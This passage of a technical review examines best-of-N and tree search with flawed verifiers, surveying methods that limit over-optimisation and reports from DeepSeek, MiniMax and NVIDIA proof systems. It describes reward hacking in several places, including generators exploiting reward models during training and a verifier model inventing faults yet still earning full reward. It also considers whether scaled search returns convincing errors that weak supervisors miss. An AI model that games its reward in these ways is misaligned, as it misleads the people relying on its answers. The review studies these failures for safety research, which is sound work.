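$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0 ,$$

where $r_t(u)$ is the true score of answers at rank $u$. The factor $1 + N\ln u$ is positive only above rank $e^{-1/N}$, which is the top 9.5% of answers at N = 10 and the top 1% at N = 100. A larger N helps as long as the answers above that rank are good enough to outweigh those below it. For soft best-of-N, the best λ is the one at which rank and true score are uncorrelated among the answers the search returns.

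Suppose an answer's true score equals its rank, except that the highest-ranked answers are worthless. The best N is 4 if the top 5% are worthless, 9 or 10 if the top 1% are, and 31 if the top 0.1% are. The labelled set must contain some of these worthless answers to reveal the problem. When only the top 0.1% are worthless, a set of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. HedgeTune would then recommend the largest N available.

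Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy score agree with the true score except at the top of its range, where they reversed the relationship. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-N at the best λ achieved a true score 10% higher than that of best-of-N from about N = 50 onwards. A more realistic test followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used an established reward model as the gold standard. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the proxies, which had 44 million. Where the gold score rose and then fell, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak without the later decline. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best λ was zero, which is equivalent to not using the verifier.

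The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random number of samples, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. For a given average proxy score, it shifts the distribution of the generator's answers almost as little as possible. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum. The user tunes one setting instead of both N and λ, but the method does not correct errors in the proxy.

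HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true score has at most one peak or trough as N grows. As Khalaf and colleagues state it, the theorem can't hold for every true score. Suppose the correct answers are those ranked between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999. Best-of-N accuracy then rises to 61% at N = 3, falls to 5% at N = 45 and climbs back to 63% at N = 1,000. Dorner and colleagues' result on extrapolation also implies that such curves exist. Curves averaged over many prompts are usually smoother, so HedgeTune is safer for them than for a single problem.

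### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues propose tail-tension early stopping, a rule that needs no labels and sets a separate limit for each problem. It estimates $n^\star$, the number of samples at which the highest score among wrong answers typically catches up with the highest among correct ones.

1. Draw 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores.
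3. Treat the distribution with the higher mean as that of the correct answers and the other as that of the wrong answers.
4. If the lower distribution has the larger spread, calculate $n^\star$ from the two means and standard deviations.
5. If the search has already drawn that many answers, stop and return the one with the highest score. Otherwise draw more and fit the mixture again.

In one set of results, on problems where best-of-N gets worse with more samples, its accuracy fell from 19.0% to 5.7%. With early stopping it fell to 11.6%, so early stopping prevented a little less than half of the loss. It also saved up to 32% of the compute. On problems where accuracy rises steadily with more samples, early stopping cannot improve accuracy, and it did not do so in the tests.

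Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with stopping rules by Kalayci and colleagues, using equal computation. The rules were about equally accurate with an average of 32 samples, at 31.6% to 31.8%. With 1,024 samples, Yano's rule reached 33.9%, compared with 31.5% to 32.2% for Kalayci's rules.

The third step is the weak point. Yano and colleagues consider a wrong assignment rare and add a safeguard against it. Correct answers scored higher on average in their data, but this may not hold for a particular problem.

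Suppose most samples share a misreading and score about 0.8 with little spread, while correct solutions average 0.6 with more spread. With enough samples, the best correct solution would outscore the misread answers. The rule treats the correct solutions as the wrong ones and may stop the search before this happens. If the misread answers have both the higher mean and the larger spread, accuracy falls steadily with N, but the rule never stops the search because the lower cluster has the smaller spread. The clusters could also reflect something unrelated to correctness, such as answer length.

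### Limits on how far the search can go

Another approach lets the search continue but limits how strongly a high score can affect the result. Huang and colleagues proposed one such method, inference-time pessimism, in 2025. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares it with soft best-of-N by writing both as rules for weighting answers. The search samples N answers, scales their scores to between 0 and 1, and picks one answer at random in proportion to its weight. The weight is $e^{r/\tau}$ in soft best-of-N and $1 + r/\tau$ in the paper's version of pessimism, where $r$ is the score and $\tau$ is a temperature.

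At τ = 0.1, an answer with a score of 1 gets 22,026 times the weight of an answer with a score of 0 under soft best-of-N, but only 11 times the weight under pessimism. However many samples the search draws, pessimism at this temperature can't make any answer more than 11 times as common as it is in the generator's ordinary output. With the flawed verifier from the theory section, which gives the top score to the 1 in 400 answers that are worthless, pessimism returns a worthless answer at most 2.75% of the time, compared with up to 63% for best-of-400.

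The same limit applies to correct answers. On a problem that the generator solves 1% of the time, even a perfect verifier would raise accuracy to only 10% at this temperature, whereas best-of-N would approach 100%. A lower temperature would relax both limits.

In later tests, the method was safe but too cautious. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, it avoided the decline seen with best-of-N but stopped improving early. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with the best choice of N mostly did better in Huang and colleagues' own experiments. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) make the same point in *From Curiosity to Caution*. Block also co-developed the method, which makes the criticism more credible. However, the comparison favours best-of-N because finding the best N requires labels.

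Sriraman and Block propose a regularised best-of-N with a different penalty, the $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence. For each answer, it counts only the part of the search's probability that exceeds M times the generator's probability, so an answer adds nothing to the penalty if the search makes it less than M times as likely. If M is 10, the generator writes an answer 1% of the time and the search returns it 30% of the time, the excess is 30% − 10% = 20%.

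A hard cap at M is a simpler rule than theirs and illustrates why such a penalty can prevent a decline. Under the cap, picking at random among the top 1/M of answers gives the highest proxy score. With M = 20, that is the top 5%, whether the search has drawn 100 samples or 100,000. Drawing more samples helps locate the top 5% more precisely but doesn't push the search further into the tail. With the flawed verifier above, about 5% of the returned answers would be worthless at any large N.

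Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate of their method does not fall as N grows and that, with suitable tuning, it is as good as any method can achieve. They also construct cases in which inference-time pessimism has an arbitrarily worse win rate. The guarantee assumes that the verifier ranks pairs of ordinary answers well. The user still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and too weak a penalty may be harmful.

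### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

A fixed limit restricts all rare answers equally, even those the verifier scores correctly. Yu and colleagues' method, which they call caution, tries to identify the individual answers whose scores are unreliable.

1. Take the internal numbers that the reward model computes at one of its layers when it reads an answer.
2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers on ordinary answers from the generator.
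3. For a new answer, measure how far the predictor's output is from the real numbers.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, and return the answer with the highest result.

The predictor should do well on answers like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones, so a large error suggests that the answer is also unlike those the reward model was trained on. Training the predictor requires questions and sampled answers, but no labels showing which answers are right.

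Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and up to N = 512 samples per question. They trained the predictor only on answers to grade-school math problems from GSM8K, so MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, test it on unfamiliar questions. Each cell of the table gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
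|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty removed most of the decline. On the other two benchmarks, the reward model made results worse, and the best approach was to ignore its scores and use the penalty alone to select the most typical answer.

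Part of the improvement probably comes from formatting. The generator had instructions to end each GSM8K answer with a marker followed by a number. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without this ending first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The accuracies on MATH-500 are also surprisingly low, given that Liu and colleagues measured 26.0% for a single answer from Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model in the same series. The grader in the caution experiments may therefore have missed many correct answers in other formats, which would make a preference for familiar formats look more valuable than it is.

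When Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share of the total score on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 76.0% at a share of 0.4, then stayed between 79.8% and 81.0% at shares of 0.6 and above. Accuracy never exceeded 74.9% when the predictor learned to imitate a random network instead of the reward model. More accurate predictors gave slightly worse results, apparently because they reproduced the reward model's internal numbers well even for unusual answers.

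Caution can't detect a mistake that the generator often makes. If a quarter of the generator's solutions to the cookie problem contain the misreading, it is familiar and gets little penalty, while a correct solution by an unusual route may get a large one. A strong generator's most valuable answers may be those least like its usual output.

### Adapting to the shape of the scores

Best-of-Tails, Hsu and colleagues' method, chooses between soft best-of-N and pessimism for each prompt, based on how the top scores are spread out. It moves towards pessimism when many answers score near the maximum, and towards soft best-of-N when high scores are rare. Hsu and colleagues call the first case a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues use that term for rare but enormous errors, a meaning that doesn't apply here because Hsu and colleagues' scores can't exceed 1.

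The algorithm sorts the N scores from highest to lowest, $r_{(1)}, r_{(2)}, \dots$, and takes the top K, where K is about $\sqrt{N}$. It then calculates

$$\hat\kappa = \frac1K \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is a constant. Each answer gets the weight $[1+(\alpha-1)\,r/\tau]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, and the algorithm picks one at random in proportion to the weights. As α approaches 1, these become the weights of soft best-of-N, and at α = 2 they are those of pessimism.

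Suppose $\kappa_0$ = 0.1 and N = 16, so K = 4. If the five highest scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, α is 1.89. If they are 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46, α is 1.32. At τ = 0.1, an answer with a score of 1 gets 13 times the weight of one with a score of 0 in the first case and 89 times in the second.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using generators of 2 to 7 billion parameters, reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion, and up to 1,024 samples. As the number of samples grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N improved and then declined. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and reached a higher peak than pessimism. Results were similar on open-ended instructions, where another reward model supplied the true scores.

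The Best-of-Tails paper acknowledges that the estimate $\hat\kappa$ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, that clusters of scores can distort it, and that users need to validate K and $\kappa_0$. A deeper limitation is that the method uses only the overall distribution of scores. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N can keep improving when the overall tail is heavy, provided correct answers dominate that tail. Conversely, a rare top score may belong to a rare mistake, which Best-of-Tails would then strongly favour.

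### Combining weak verifiers

All the methods so far try to limit the effect of the verifier's errors. Weaver, which Iyengar tested on MATH-500 and GPQA, tries to reduce the errors themselves by combining many verifiers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. They started with 33 reward models and language-model judges of 7 to 72 billion parameters, whose success rates differed by up to 37.5%. Weights learned from the full set of correct answers beat a plain average of the scores by up to 11.2 points. But learning the weights from only 1% of the labels reduced accuracy by 20.1% on average.

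Weaver avoids this loss by estimating the weights mainly from how often the verifiers agree.

1. Convert every verifier's scores into accept or reject, and drop verifiers of low quality.
2. Use answers to about 1% of the questions, typically 5 to 10 of them, to estimate $p$, the overall share of correct samples.
3. Estimate each verifier's true-accept and false-accept rates from the verdicts on all samples.
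4. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each sample is correct, and return the most probable one.

The third step works because accurate verifiers must agree with one another. Let $d_i$ be a verifier's true-accept rate minus its false-accept rate. If two verifiers make independent errors, the covariance of their verdicts is

$$c_{ij} = p(1-p)\,d_i d_j .$$

With three verifiers, the three covariances determine all three values, for example $d_1^2 = c_{12}c_{13}/\big(c_{23}\,p(1-p)\big)$. Weaver fits equivalent equations for all pairs of verifiers at once.

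The calculation gives wrong estimates when verifiers share errors. Suppose half the samples are correct and three verifiers each accept 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the first two are copies of each other, they always agree, which raises their estimated accuracy. The estimated acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers are then 100% and 0% for the copies, but 58% and 42% for the third verifier, which is just as accurate. Real verifiers are not exact copies, but any blind spot they share biases the estimates in the same direction.

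No weighting or voting rule can separate correct answers from wrong ones that fool every verifier, because both get the same verdicts. If 5% of wrong answers fool every verifier and the combination judges all other answers perfectly, accept/reject sampling can reach at most 83% accuracy on a problem with p = 0.2 and 17% on one with p = 0.01.

The reported gains are nevertheless large. With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. It beat majority voting by 13.5% and the plain average by 17.1%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a single verifier with 400 million parameters, 175 times smaller than the generator, to reproduce the combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%, though it presumably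 reproduces any errors that the larger verifiers share. On GPQA, however, Iyengar found that Weaver's top-scored answer was right less often than a single judge's choice, which suggests that the gains may not carry over to every setting.

The multi-agent verification method of Lifshitz and colleagues gives every verifier an equal vote. The verifiers ran on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each was prompted to check one aspect of an answer. For each subject, Lifshitz and colleagues kept the set of verifiers that worked best on 64 to 100 validation questions. The table averages their results on four benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, science and programming, with 16 samples per question.

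| Generator | Aspect verifiers | Majority vote | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.4% | 31.4% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8% | 53.6% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.5% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 76.9% | 75.9% |

The advantage over majority voting shrinks from 8 points for Mistral-7B to less than 3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and becomes a loss of about 1 point for GPT-4o. Two of the benchmarks had only 100 test questions, so the GPT-4o loss could easily be chance. The pattern fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers catch fewer of a stronger generator's errors. Shared errors may also contribute, because a new prompt changes what a model checks for without adding to its knowledge.

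### Tree search guided by uncertainty

In step-by-step search, an estimate of the PRM's uncertainty could show where its scores need more checking. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports a failed attempt to use such estimates. The researchers trained a second model to predict when the PRM's scores were likely to be wrong, and the search generated more continuations than usual at steps where the predicted uncertainty was high.

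In *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, the uncertainty model made good predictions on new examples similar to its training data, but this did not improve the search. The method only matched plain beam search with instruction-tuned generators. The other generators had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and their accuracy consistently fell as the search used more computation. The researchers attribute this to the search reaching partial solutions unlike any in the training data, where the uncertainty model becomes unreliable for the same reason as the PRM.

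The extra computation may also have gone to the wrong steps. Generating more candidates at an uncertain step makes a correct one more likely to appear, but it also increases selection pressure where the PRM is least reliable. Caution instead lowers the scores it estimates to be least reliable.

Other studies report success with different estimates of uncertainty. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) replaces each single score with a distribution of plausible scores and uses the spread when selecting partial solutions. Coverage was higher than with a conventional value model, but coverage does not measure whether the search could pick out the correct answer at the end. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) switch off random parts of the PRM and measure how much its score changes. A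 second model, trained by reinforcement learning, allocates the computation. They report that the method reduces the harm from unfamiliar partial solutions.

These methods estimate uncertainty in different ways and the studies used different tests, so the negative result does not rule out the whole approach. It does show that accurate uncertainty estimates on ordinary solutions are not enough. Song and colleagues' method would also miss an error that the PRM makes with high confidence, because the score would hardly change when parts of the network are switched off.

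### Which methods need true labels

A supervisor who can't judge the generator's answers has few true labels, or none for the hardest problems. The methods differ in where they use labels and in what they assume in place of labels.

| Method | Use of true labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune | Scores for a calibration set | New problems resemble that set |
| Tail-tension early stopping | None | The higher-scoring cluster is the correct one |
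| Inference-time pessimism, regularised best-of-N | Tuning the strength of the limit | The verifier is reliable on ordinary answers |
| Caution | Tuning the strength of the penalty | Scores are more reliable for familiar answers |
| Best-of-Tails | Tuning its constants | The spread of top scores shows how far to trust them |
| Weaver | Answers to about 1% of questions | Verifiers make independent errors |
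| Multi-agent verification | Choosing the verifiers | The chosen verifiers catch different errors |

The methods that use labels only for tuning can run on default settings without labels, but the user then can't tell whether those settings suit the problem.

Early stopping, pessimism and Best-of-Tails use only scores, so they can't detect when the highest-scored answers are wrong. They would treat two problems with identical scores the same way, even if the top-scored answers were correct on one and wrong on the other. Caution also uses the familiarity of an answer, and Weaver uses agreement among verifiers, but a common mistake can be familiar and accepted by many verifiers.

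Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a more powerful reward model or a language-model judge could supply the true scores for HedgeTune. That works when a better judge exists and is too expensive to use on every answer, but it doesn't help a supervisor whose best judge is the weak verifier. Weaver's requirement is easier to meet because experts might be able to settle 5 to 10 hard questions, though at great expense. With so few answers, the estimate of $p$ would be rough.

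The limit could also be tuned on labels from easier problems, but the best setting may change with difficulty. In Snell and colleagues' tests, more beam search lowered accuracy on easy problems and raised it on moderately hard ones, so a limit tuned on the easy problems would have been too strict for the harder ones. But under the theory of top scores, wrong answers should catch up with correct ones sooner on hard problems because there are more of them, so a limit tuned on easy problems would be too loose. Labels on the hard problems are needed to find out which applies.

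## Reports from large-scale systems

Companies that build large AI systems also describe how they use verifiers, but they usually publish a final score with few comparison runs, so it is hard to tell how much the verifier contributed. The developers reported most of the scores below.

### From reward models to long chains of reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek tried PRMs and tree search without success. To train its model to reason, the company used a program that compared final answers with a key or ran code on test cases. It used no neural reward model for whole answers or for steps, because it had found that a generator learns to exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

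During this training, the accuracy of R1-Zero, the first version, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. Its answers also grew much longer, because the model rechecked its steps and tried alternatives before finishing. Some of the search therefore happened within a single answer. A majority vote over several answers raised accuracy to 86.7% without a verifier.

DeepSeek's objection to reward models concerns training, in which the generator learns to exploit the reward model's errors. In best-of-N the generator stays fixed and its answers trigger those errors only by chance, so the objection is weaker evidence against PRMs at test time. DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests without an answer key, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use risked the same exploitation.

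### Proofs written and checked by one model

Shao, Luo and colleagues describe DeepSeek's return to a learned verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). The verifier was for proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key. Mathematicians marked proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a model learned to list the faults in a proof and predict its mark. At first the model could invent faults and still earn full reward if it predicted the right mark, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real.

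The final model both writes and checks proofs. For a hard problem, it writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each round, it then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of that proof's checks and writes a revised proof for every pair, 512 in all. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts gave the model's proofs full credit on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

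If the checks made independent errors, a wrong proof that passes a single check 90% of the time would pass all 64 only 0.1% of the time. The rule also rejects good proofs, since one that passes a single check 99% of the time would pass all 64 only 53% of the time. Extra checks don't help with a flaw the model never notices.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, describe a similar search for M3, a general-purpose model from the company MiniMax. A company blog post, MiniMax's *MaxProof*, gives the typical settings:

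1. M3 writes 32 proofs.
2. It checks each proof four times, which gives a score between 0 and 1, and summarises the proof's idea and main problem in a sentence.
3. The search picks four varied, high-scoring proofs to revise. It keeps any proof with a perfect verdict unchanged.
4. M3 writes two new versions of each chosen proof. One repairs the faults that the checks found, and the other takes a new direction. M3 sees the summaries of other attempts while it writes.
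5. M3 checks the new proofs and adds them to the pool. The search returns to step 3 until at least two proofs have passed all four checks, or until ten rounds are over.
6. The perfect proofs, or the top four if the search ran out of rounds, enter a knockout tournament. M3 compares two proofs at a time, and the majority of three votes decides each match.

With these settings, a search generates at most 112 proofs and runs at most 448 checks, far fewer than DeepSeek's search. A wrong proof that passes a single check 90% of the time would pass four independent checks 66% of the time. Requiring two proofs with perfect scores gives some protection, but two revisions of the same proof can share a mistake. With this search, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 out of 42 on USAMO 2026, the United States olympiad.

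MiniMax designed its training verifier to accept as few wrong proofs as possible, even if it rejected more correct ones. It had trained an earlier model, M2, with a single judge. During that training, the share of proofs that the judge scored highly but an independent grader scored poorly rose from 2.9% to 8.0%, and proof length grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. For M3, a program first rejected malformed proofs, and a model rewrote the rest in a standard format. Three differently configured judges then scored each proof, and the lowest score counted.

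These judges were mainly frontier models from outside the company, because MiniMax's own models could not yet judge proofs reliably. M3 then learned to reproduce their combined verdicts. So a verifier that was probably stronger than M3 supervised its training, while M3 checked its own work at test time. Like DeepSeekMath-V2, the system only partly tests the weak-verifier case, because the verifier and generator share the same weights. The verifier may still be the weaker of the two, since the self-verification experiments showed that a model can be worse at checking than at solving.

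*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) compares test-time search with single attempts for a model called SU-01. The model scored 21 on IMO 2025 with single attempts and 35 with search. On USAMO 2026, it scored 15 with single attempts and 35 with search. Part of the difference may come from the grading, because an automatic grader marked the single attempts and human experts marked the search results.

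### A verifier panel at the 2026 Olympiad

NVIDIA's entry for IMO 2026 comes with much better comparisons. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters. One was the general release, and the other two were trained further on proofs, one from worked examples and the other by reinforcement learning. All three wrote proofs, and the two specialised versions each checked every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks.

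The developers collected 300 proofs to compare acceptance rules and had a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 decide which were correct. The last column of the table gives the ceiling for a problem with p = 0.2, calculated with the formula for accept/reject sampling.

| Verifier | Full marks needed | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Ceiling, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
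| General release | 8 of 8 | 77.2% | 31.6% | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 35.8% | 12.4% | 42% |
| Worked examples | 8 of 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 63% |
| Both specialised versions | 16 of 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 81% |
| Both specialised versions | 14 of 16 | 40.6% | 17.0% | 37% |
| Both specialised versions | 12 of 16 | 69.1% | 25.4% | 40% |

The sample contains unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates are useful for comparing the rules but don't describe the system's ordinary output. The rates are also uncertain, and the 17.0% could plausibly be anywhere from 6.5% to 27.9%. The strictest rule still has by far the highest ceiling, but it rejects four-fifths of the correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues chose it because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search, while a correct proof that is rejected stays in the pool for revision.

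The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs that passed the strictest rule, and 6 out of 7 to another. The remaining proof got 0 because it depended on an invalid symmetry argument. All three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks in all eight of their checks, so no voting rule could have caught the error.

At the competition, official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The system's own verifiers and the outside jury had both estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from problems 3 and 6, on which the official graders gave one point each. The jury's models, from three other companies, overrated the same proofs as Nemotron did, although Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from other families usually help more. Two problems are too few to show how common such shared errors are.

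More attempts from the same model added little. On 30 development problems, doubling the first-round attempts by the reinforcement-learning version from 128 to 256 raised the jury's total for the top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139 out of 210. Adding 64 attempts by the other specialised version instead, which used about the same number of tokens, raised it to 159. The second model solved problems that the first kept missing, so the original total had been limited by a lack of correct proofs as well as by errors in judging them. The verifiers were again as large as the generators and came from the same base model.

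### A judge that reads every solution together

Checking each proof separately, as these systems do during the search, loses information that a comparison would reveal. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that compares all its candidates at once. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The system writes up to 29 solutions using text, images and code. Each of three judges then reads the full reasoning behind every solution in a single prompt and picks a first and second choice. A first choice counts for two points and a second choice for one, and the two results with the most points become the two guesses the benchmark allows.

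ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, measured the system's score at 72.9% on unpublished puzzles. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. Most of this difference probably comes from combining several models and ways of working. The judges' contribution is measured more directly on the public puzzles, where selecting answers with judges solved seven more test instances than a majority vote, for 13% of the system's total cost. Their contribution matters most when the correct answer is in the minority.

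Land also found that repeated revision made results worse because it reduced the variety of solutions, whereas revision was central to the proof systems. This difference may arise because a critic can point to a gap in a proof, but a wrong rule for a puzzle may fit every example. Land built the system from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so the judges were probably not much weaker than the generators.

### Rubrics for code

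For coding agents, which use a language model to edit software, the verifier can be stronger than the generator. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the code and wrote a checklist, or rubric, for each software issue, and GPT-5 decided whether a proposed change met each criterion. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A change that meets two essential criteria of weight 3 and fails a minor one of weight 1 scores 6/7.

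Two smaller Qwen3 models each proposed 16 changes for every issue in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of issues that the chosen change resolved.

| Selection from 16 changes | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5's direct score | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
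| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics achieved 62% of the possible gain for the first generator and 56% for the second, so even verifiers much stronger than the generator left a large gap. Rubrics may have done better than generated tests because a test must run correctly before it can distinguish good changes from bad ones. When the researchers varied the model that wrote the rubrics, frontier models did best, so this comparison does not support using a weak one.

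The hidden tests that decided whether a change was correct also have gaps. The researchers examined changes that passed these tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed criteria useful, often because they caught a change that missed the root cause of the issue or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 also graded the rubrics, so its assessment is not independent.

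### Exact checkers

Lean rejects invalid proofs, but a system that starts from ordinary language must first translate the problem into Lean. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to state the problem and answer in Lean. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compares this statement with the original question. If the judge accepts it, a fourth model writes the proof and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the judge decides whether to repair the Lean code or solve the problem again.

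Wrong answers can get through in the translation. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, the system proved 19 answers with the judge, and all 19 were correct. Without the judge it proved only 11, and five of those were wrong. The proofs of those five were valid, but the statements they proved did not match the questions. An exact checker that can't solve anything itself can thus supervise a strong generator if something reliable checks the translation.

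Leang and colleagues report that their system solved all six problems of IMO 2026 with a 7-billion-parameter model doing the initial reasoning. The system itself wrote the statements it proved, so this result is not comparable with NVIDIA's official marks. With the same checker but no feedback from failed proofs, 8 to 16 independent attempts per problem solved only one of the six. Lean could reject the wrong attempts, but there were too few correct ones to select.

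### Accuracy as the search grows

None of these reports plots human-graded accuracy against the number of samples for a 2026 frontier model. NVIDIA's results by search round are the closest. The table gives the jury's total for accepted proofs on the 30 development problems.

| Search round | Reinforcement-learning version alone | All three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 91 |
| 2 | 82 | 160 |
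| 3 | 109 | 167 |
| 4 | 137 | 167 |
| 6 | 151 | 167 |
| 8 | 152 | 167 |

The totals level off, but they could not have fallen, because a problem adds its marks once the system accepts a proof, and a wrong proof adds few or none. Human marks are available for only two times in NVIDIA's search. The system had 30 points when the competition ended. It kept working on problem 6 and found a better proof after more than eight hours, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave 4 points instead of 1. That would have raised the total to 33, so a longer search helped in this one case.

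The other curves measure different things. Shao and colleagues show proofs improving over up to seven rounds of revision, but their own verifier scored the proofs, so the curve would not show any error that the verifier consistently makes. MiniMax plots the best score in the pool after each round, which is closer to coverage, and marks the problems where the tournament did not select the best proof. Raghavendra and colleagues use real tests to measure the accuracy of selected changes, but only up to 16 samples and with verifiers stronger than the generator. To detect over-optimisation, a developer would need to have independent graders score the selected answer at every budget, and to continue the search after the first answer is accepted.

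## What the evidence implies for scaling test-time compute safely

Without such measurements for frontier systems, arguments about whether large searches are safe rest on theory and on experiments with smaller models. The main worry is that better generators make mistakes that are harder to catch. More search would then return more convincing mistakes on the questions where people rely on the verifier because they can't check the answer themselves.

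### Better generators and harder questions

The first step of this argument has good support, since nearly all the verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' tests rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers from stronger generators. But stronger generators also make fewer mistakes, so users don't necessarily receive more wrong answers.

People tend to give a better system harder questions. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 17% of wrong ones, the rejection rate that Zhou and colleagues measured for one strong generator. If the generator gets only half of the harder questions right, 47% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong, compared with 50% without the verifier.

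More search makes the errors worse only if the verifier gives graded scores and some wrong answers outscore nearly all the correct ones. In many of the benchmark tests, performance plateaued instead of declining.

There is also little evidence that the selected errors fool people, because most of the experiments measured what programs and models accept. At the 2026 Olympiad, the jury of outside models and NVIDIA's own verifiers overrated the same proofs, but the human graders marked them down. Those graders were experts marking problems with known solutions, which is much easier than supervising answers to an open question.

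### What limits selection

Although selection can return only what the generator writes, a large search reaches answers that a user would otherwise hardly ever see. Wahi calculates an example with five possible outputs, in which the scorer gives its top score to a nearly worthless output that the generator writes 0.5% of the time. That output appears in 39% of searches of 100 samples and 99% of searches of 1,000. The average true score of the selected output is 0.31 for a single sample, rises to about 0.68 as the number of samples grows, and then falls towards 0.10.

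Selection pressure can become large even though the KL distance of best-of-N increases only with the logarithm of N. As Wahi points out, a logarithm has no ceiling. Doubling N adds at most 0.69 nats to the bound on that distance, but it can nearly double how often the search returns one rare, overrated answer.

A user can switch selection off more easily than they can undo training. Setting N, the number of sampled answers, to 1 restores the original generator's behavior, whereas undoing training requires an earlier copy of the model. This advantage lasts only as long as nobody uses the selected answers to change the system.

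### Selecting with a verifier and training on it

Hou's experiment used a faulty verifier for both training and test-time search, and the results seem to favour using it for training. But the verifier's errors were random, so they averaged out over a training run. A verifier that consistently overrates one kind of answer can teach the generator to produce more answers of that kind.

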